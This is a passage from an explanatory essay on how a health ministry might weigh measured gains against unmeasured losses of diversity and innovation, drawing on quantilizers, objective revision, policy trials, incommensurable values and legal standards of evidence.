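This conclusion depends on how much the free hospitals preserve. If they made only a fifth of the discoveries that uniformity would otherwise prevent, the mixed plan would score 80, 0 and −120. Its largest shortfall would be 120, and the varied plan, with a largest shortfall of 100, would become the safest choice. The result also depends on which rows are included. An analyst who added a slowdown of 0.10 would make the uniform plan look far worse, even if nobody thought such a slowdown was likely. With this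 method, analysts don't have to guess which loss is most likely, but they do have to judge which losses to include.

### Limiting and revising the objective

A ministry can also reduce the damage from an incomplete metric by not maximising it. Cross and colleagues recommend AI designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of actions, rather than always taking the one with the highest score.

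Suppose a ministry has 1,000 ordinary reform plans, with measured gains spread evenly between zero and one year of life expectancy. Choosing at random from the top 10 per cent gives an average gain of 0.95 years. Each plan is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from all 1,000, so if no plan has a negative unmeasured loss, the expected loss is at most ten times the average for all the plans. Choosing the plan with the largest measured gain could bring a loss 1,000 times the average, if that plan were the only harmful one.

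The ministry gives up very little measured gain for this guarantee and doesn't have to measure the loss, but the method requires a collection of plans that are mostly harmless. If the average plan already damages variety, ten times that damage could be severe. The guarantee also applies to one choice at a time, so losses can accumulate if the ministry repeats the procedure in 50 fields of medicine.

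Another option is to revise the objective at intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who used a model of a recommender to illustrate how optimisers sacrifice omitted attributes, also prove when revision helps. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to provide that increase. In the recommender model, the scarcest attribute always has the highest sensitivity.

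The guarantee of improvement has three main conditions. The optimiser must be efficient, reducing omitted attributes only to raise the ones in its objective. The objective must contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. And the world must change slowly enough between revisions that the ranking of attributes by sensitivity stays roughly correct. Without efficiency, an optimiser could destroy a great deal of diversity for almost no revenue, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

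In the worked case, revenue and engagement quality start out scarcest, so they are the right attributes to include. The guarantee holds until diversity has fallen to about 4.8 and the other two have risen to the same level. True utility is then 19.95, out of a maximum of 20. Beyond this point, a designer who leaves the objective unchanged risks a loss.

An even better result is possible if the optimiser can hold everything outside its current objective fixed. The designers then include the most and the least sensitive attributes at each revision, which in this case leads to the best state in four steps:

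| Objective | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 17.00 |
| Revenue and wellbeing | 5.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and wellbeing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.00 |

Each objective contains at most two attributes, yet the designers lose nothing in the end. They still have to know which attributes matter most and least at each stage, including ones they can't easily measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to stop an optimiser from changing a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

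A ministry that reviewed its targets every five years could notice that hospitals had become alike and respond, but it would miss an invention that was never made. Periodic review therefore works best for losses that become visible before they are hard to reverse.

### Trials, expiry dates and exceptions

Laws and institutions can produce some of the missing evidence. If a ministry introduces the uniform plan in half its regions, the other half provide a comparison. An expiry date on the plan forces the ministry to look at the results, and an exemption lets some hospitals keep working differently.

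An expiry date can also change the break-even calculation. Suppose the uniform plan ends after ten years and improvement returns to 0.20 years per calendar year. The country has gained one year and lost 0.2, so it stays 0.8 years ahead. Even if half of the original gain disappears when the rules end, it is still 0.3 years ahead. Both results assume that hospitals can start experimenting again. If the people who knew how to do so have retired, improvement may remain slow after the rules end.

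Massachusetts combined all of these devices in its 2006 health reform, which required most residents to have health insurance and subsidised it for many of them. Some of the money depended on a federal waiver, an exception to the rules of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Such waivers last for a fixed period, and states must evaluate them and apply for renewal.

Benjamin Sommers, Sharon Long and Katherine Baicker (2014) compared deaths among adults under 65 in Massachusetts with deaths in similar counties elsewhere. Mortality fell by 2.9 per cent relative to those counties, or about one fewer death a year for every 830 adults who gained insurance. Robert Kaestner (2016) reanalysed the data and argued that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The dispute came too late to affect the main decision, because Congress had used the Massachusetts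 reform as a model for its national health law in 2010. The reform's supporters considered it enough that the trial had shown the scheme could work administratively.

Regional trials can also mislead if the regions are unrepresentative. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 policy experiments in China since 1980 and found that over 80 per cent took place in areas richer than average. Local politicians also made unusual efforts to make the experiments succeed. Such a policy may produce much worse results when a national government copies it than it did in the trial.

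### Values that share no common scale

Some people would reject any attempt to price diversity, however good the data. Sunstein distinguishes this objection from a lack of knowledge. Human dignity, for example, may differ in kind from money, so that no sum is equivalent to it. Longer lives and a variety of ways of living could differ from each other in the same way.

One way to test whether two plans are equally good is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a minister has studied the uniform and varied plans and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, adding a week of life expectancy to the uniform plan should make it the better one. If she still can't say which is better, the original plans weren't equal.

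Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. On his view, reason rules out some options but doesn't rank the rest, and a person can reasonably choose any of the rest. Ruth Chang thinks such options can still be compared as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that people should make these hard choices themselves instead of leaving them to a machine, because their values develop partly through how they respond.

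On either view, the minister should reject any plan that provides both shorter lives and less variety than another. She should also avoid giving up very different amounts of health for the same amount of variety. If she gives up 10,000 QALYs to protect variety in heart surgery but refuses to give up 1,000 for an equal amount of variety in children's medicine, reversing both decisions would preserve just as much variety and gain 9,000 QALYs. To see this, she must be able to recognise equal amounts of variety, but she doesn't need an exchange rate between variety and health.

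Sunstein goes further and argues that a government can't avoid assigning some value to dignity, because every decision implies one. If Raz or Chang is right, a single decision need not imply such a value. The minister could choose the varied plan today without committing herself to the same choice if it meant giving up a slightly larger gain in life expectancy. Over hundreds of similar decisions, however, she would need to trade variety against life expectancy at a nearly consistent rate to avoid waste. Sunstein accepts that in rare cases regulators may simply have to pick.

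### The case against protecting unmeasured variety

Measured gains often mean that particular people don't die. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world adopted the same 19-point checklist. Anyone who opposed the checklist for making operating theatres more alike would have needed a very good reason. The cardiologist John Hampton wrote in 1983 that doctors' freedom to treat patients as they saw fit had, at best, hidden their ignorance.

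Keeping variety for the sake of knowledge can also lead to deaths. After 2014 some US states expanded Medicaid and others didn't, which let Sarah Miller, Norman Johnson and Laura Wherry (2021) compare them. They estimated that about 15,600 people aged 55 to 64 died over four years because their states had refused to expand it. The comparison provided better evidence than the Massachusetts reform, but no ethics committee would have approved it as an experiment.

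Opponents can also object to any reform by claiming an unmeasured loss. If innovation continues after hospitals adopt common standards, an opponent can say that it would have been faster without them. Ginsburg worries about this kind of argument in competition law. He wants judges to consider effects on innovation, but thinks that letting them consider vague public goals would give them unlimited discretion. A reform can also have unmeasured benefits, and a comparison that includes only the unmeasured losses is as biased as one that leaves them out. For example, people who stay healthy for longer have more time to invent things and teach unusual skills.

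A diversity index would replace the vague objection with a number, but hospitals could raise their scores without adding useful diversity. A hospital with one treatment could divide it into four protocols with trivial differences and raise its effective number of treatments from 1 to 4. An index that allowed for similarity would prevent this only if somebody independent judged how similar the protocols were. A hospital could also raise its score by giving some patients a treatment that is different but clearly worse. Chang argues that a measurable stand-in for a value can't work across a wide range of circumstances, and this applies to a diversity index as much as to life expectancy.

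These objections are strongest when the gain is large and well established, and weaker when officials assume that a good local result will appear everywhere. After Ontario told its hospitals to use surgical checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent across 101 hospitals, a change that could be due to chance. Supporters of uniformity who cite lives saved therefore also need evidence that the gain will occur wherever the practice is required.

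### What someone who claims a loss should have to show

American courts have had to decide how much weight an unquantified claim deserves. In 2001 an appeals court rejected two baby-food companies' claim that their merger would encourage innovation, calling it speculative because the companies offered neither data nor a theory. In 1991 another court overturned a ban on asbestos products, partly because the government had relied on saving an unquantified number of lives more than 13 years in the future. That court said unquantified benefits could decide close cases but not outweigh a large measured difference. The Supreme Court has been more lenient where evidence is impossible to obtain, as with the harm that swearing on television does to children.

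Ginsburg would require a party to quantify whatever it can, show convincingly that it can't quantify the rest, and give a sound theoretical reason to expect a real and substantial effect. He would also discount a claimed loss by the chance that it would occur. For a loss of diversity or innovation, this suggests that a claimant should have to:

- name the practices or ways of life that would disappear, and explain why their differences matter;
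- explain how the measured gain causes the loss, since the two may not compete at all;
- calculate the break-even size of the loss and give evidence, such as a comparison case or an upper limit, that the loss could be that large;
- explain why a trial, an exception or a separate research budget couldn't protect the same thing more cheaply;
- say what observations would count against the claim, and when they could be available.

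The standard of evidence should depend on whether the decision is reversible. If a ministry can easily withdraw a plan, it can ask for stronger evidence of loss before giving up a gain in health. If the plan would permanently destroy something, a plausible mechanism and a modest chance of a large loss may be enough to justify waiting, as long as the ministry can learn something in the meantime. A fixed rule such as the one in the asbestos case would automatically reject most claims about innovation, because most of an invention's benefits come more than 13 years later.

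Opponents of the uniform plan could meet some of these requirements. They could name the treatments that hospitals would drop and use past discoveries to estimate how much hospitals contribute to longer lives. Over a 100-year horizon, they would have no case if that contribution had never reached 0.02 years per calendar year, and a serious one if it had been 0.04 or more. But they would probably fail to show that the ministry had to reject the plan, because exempting a fifth of hospitals might preserve most of the discoveries and provide most of the immediate gain.
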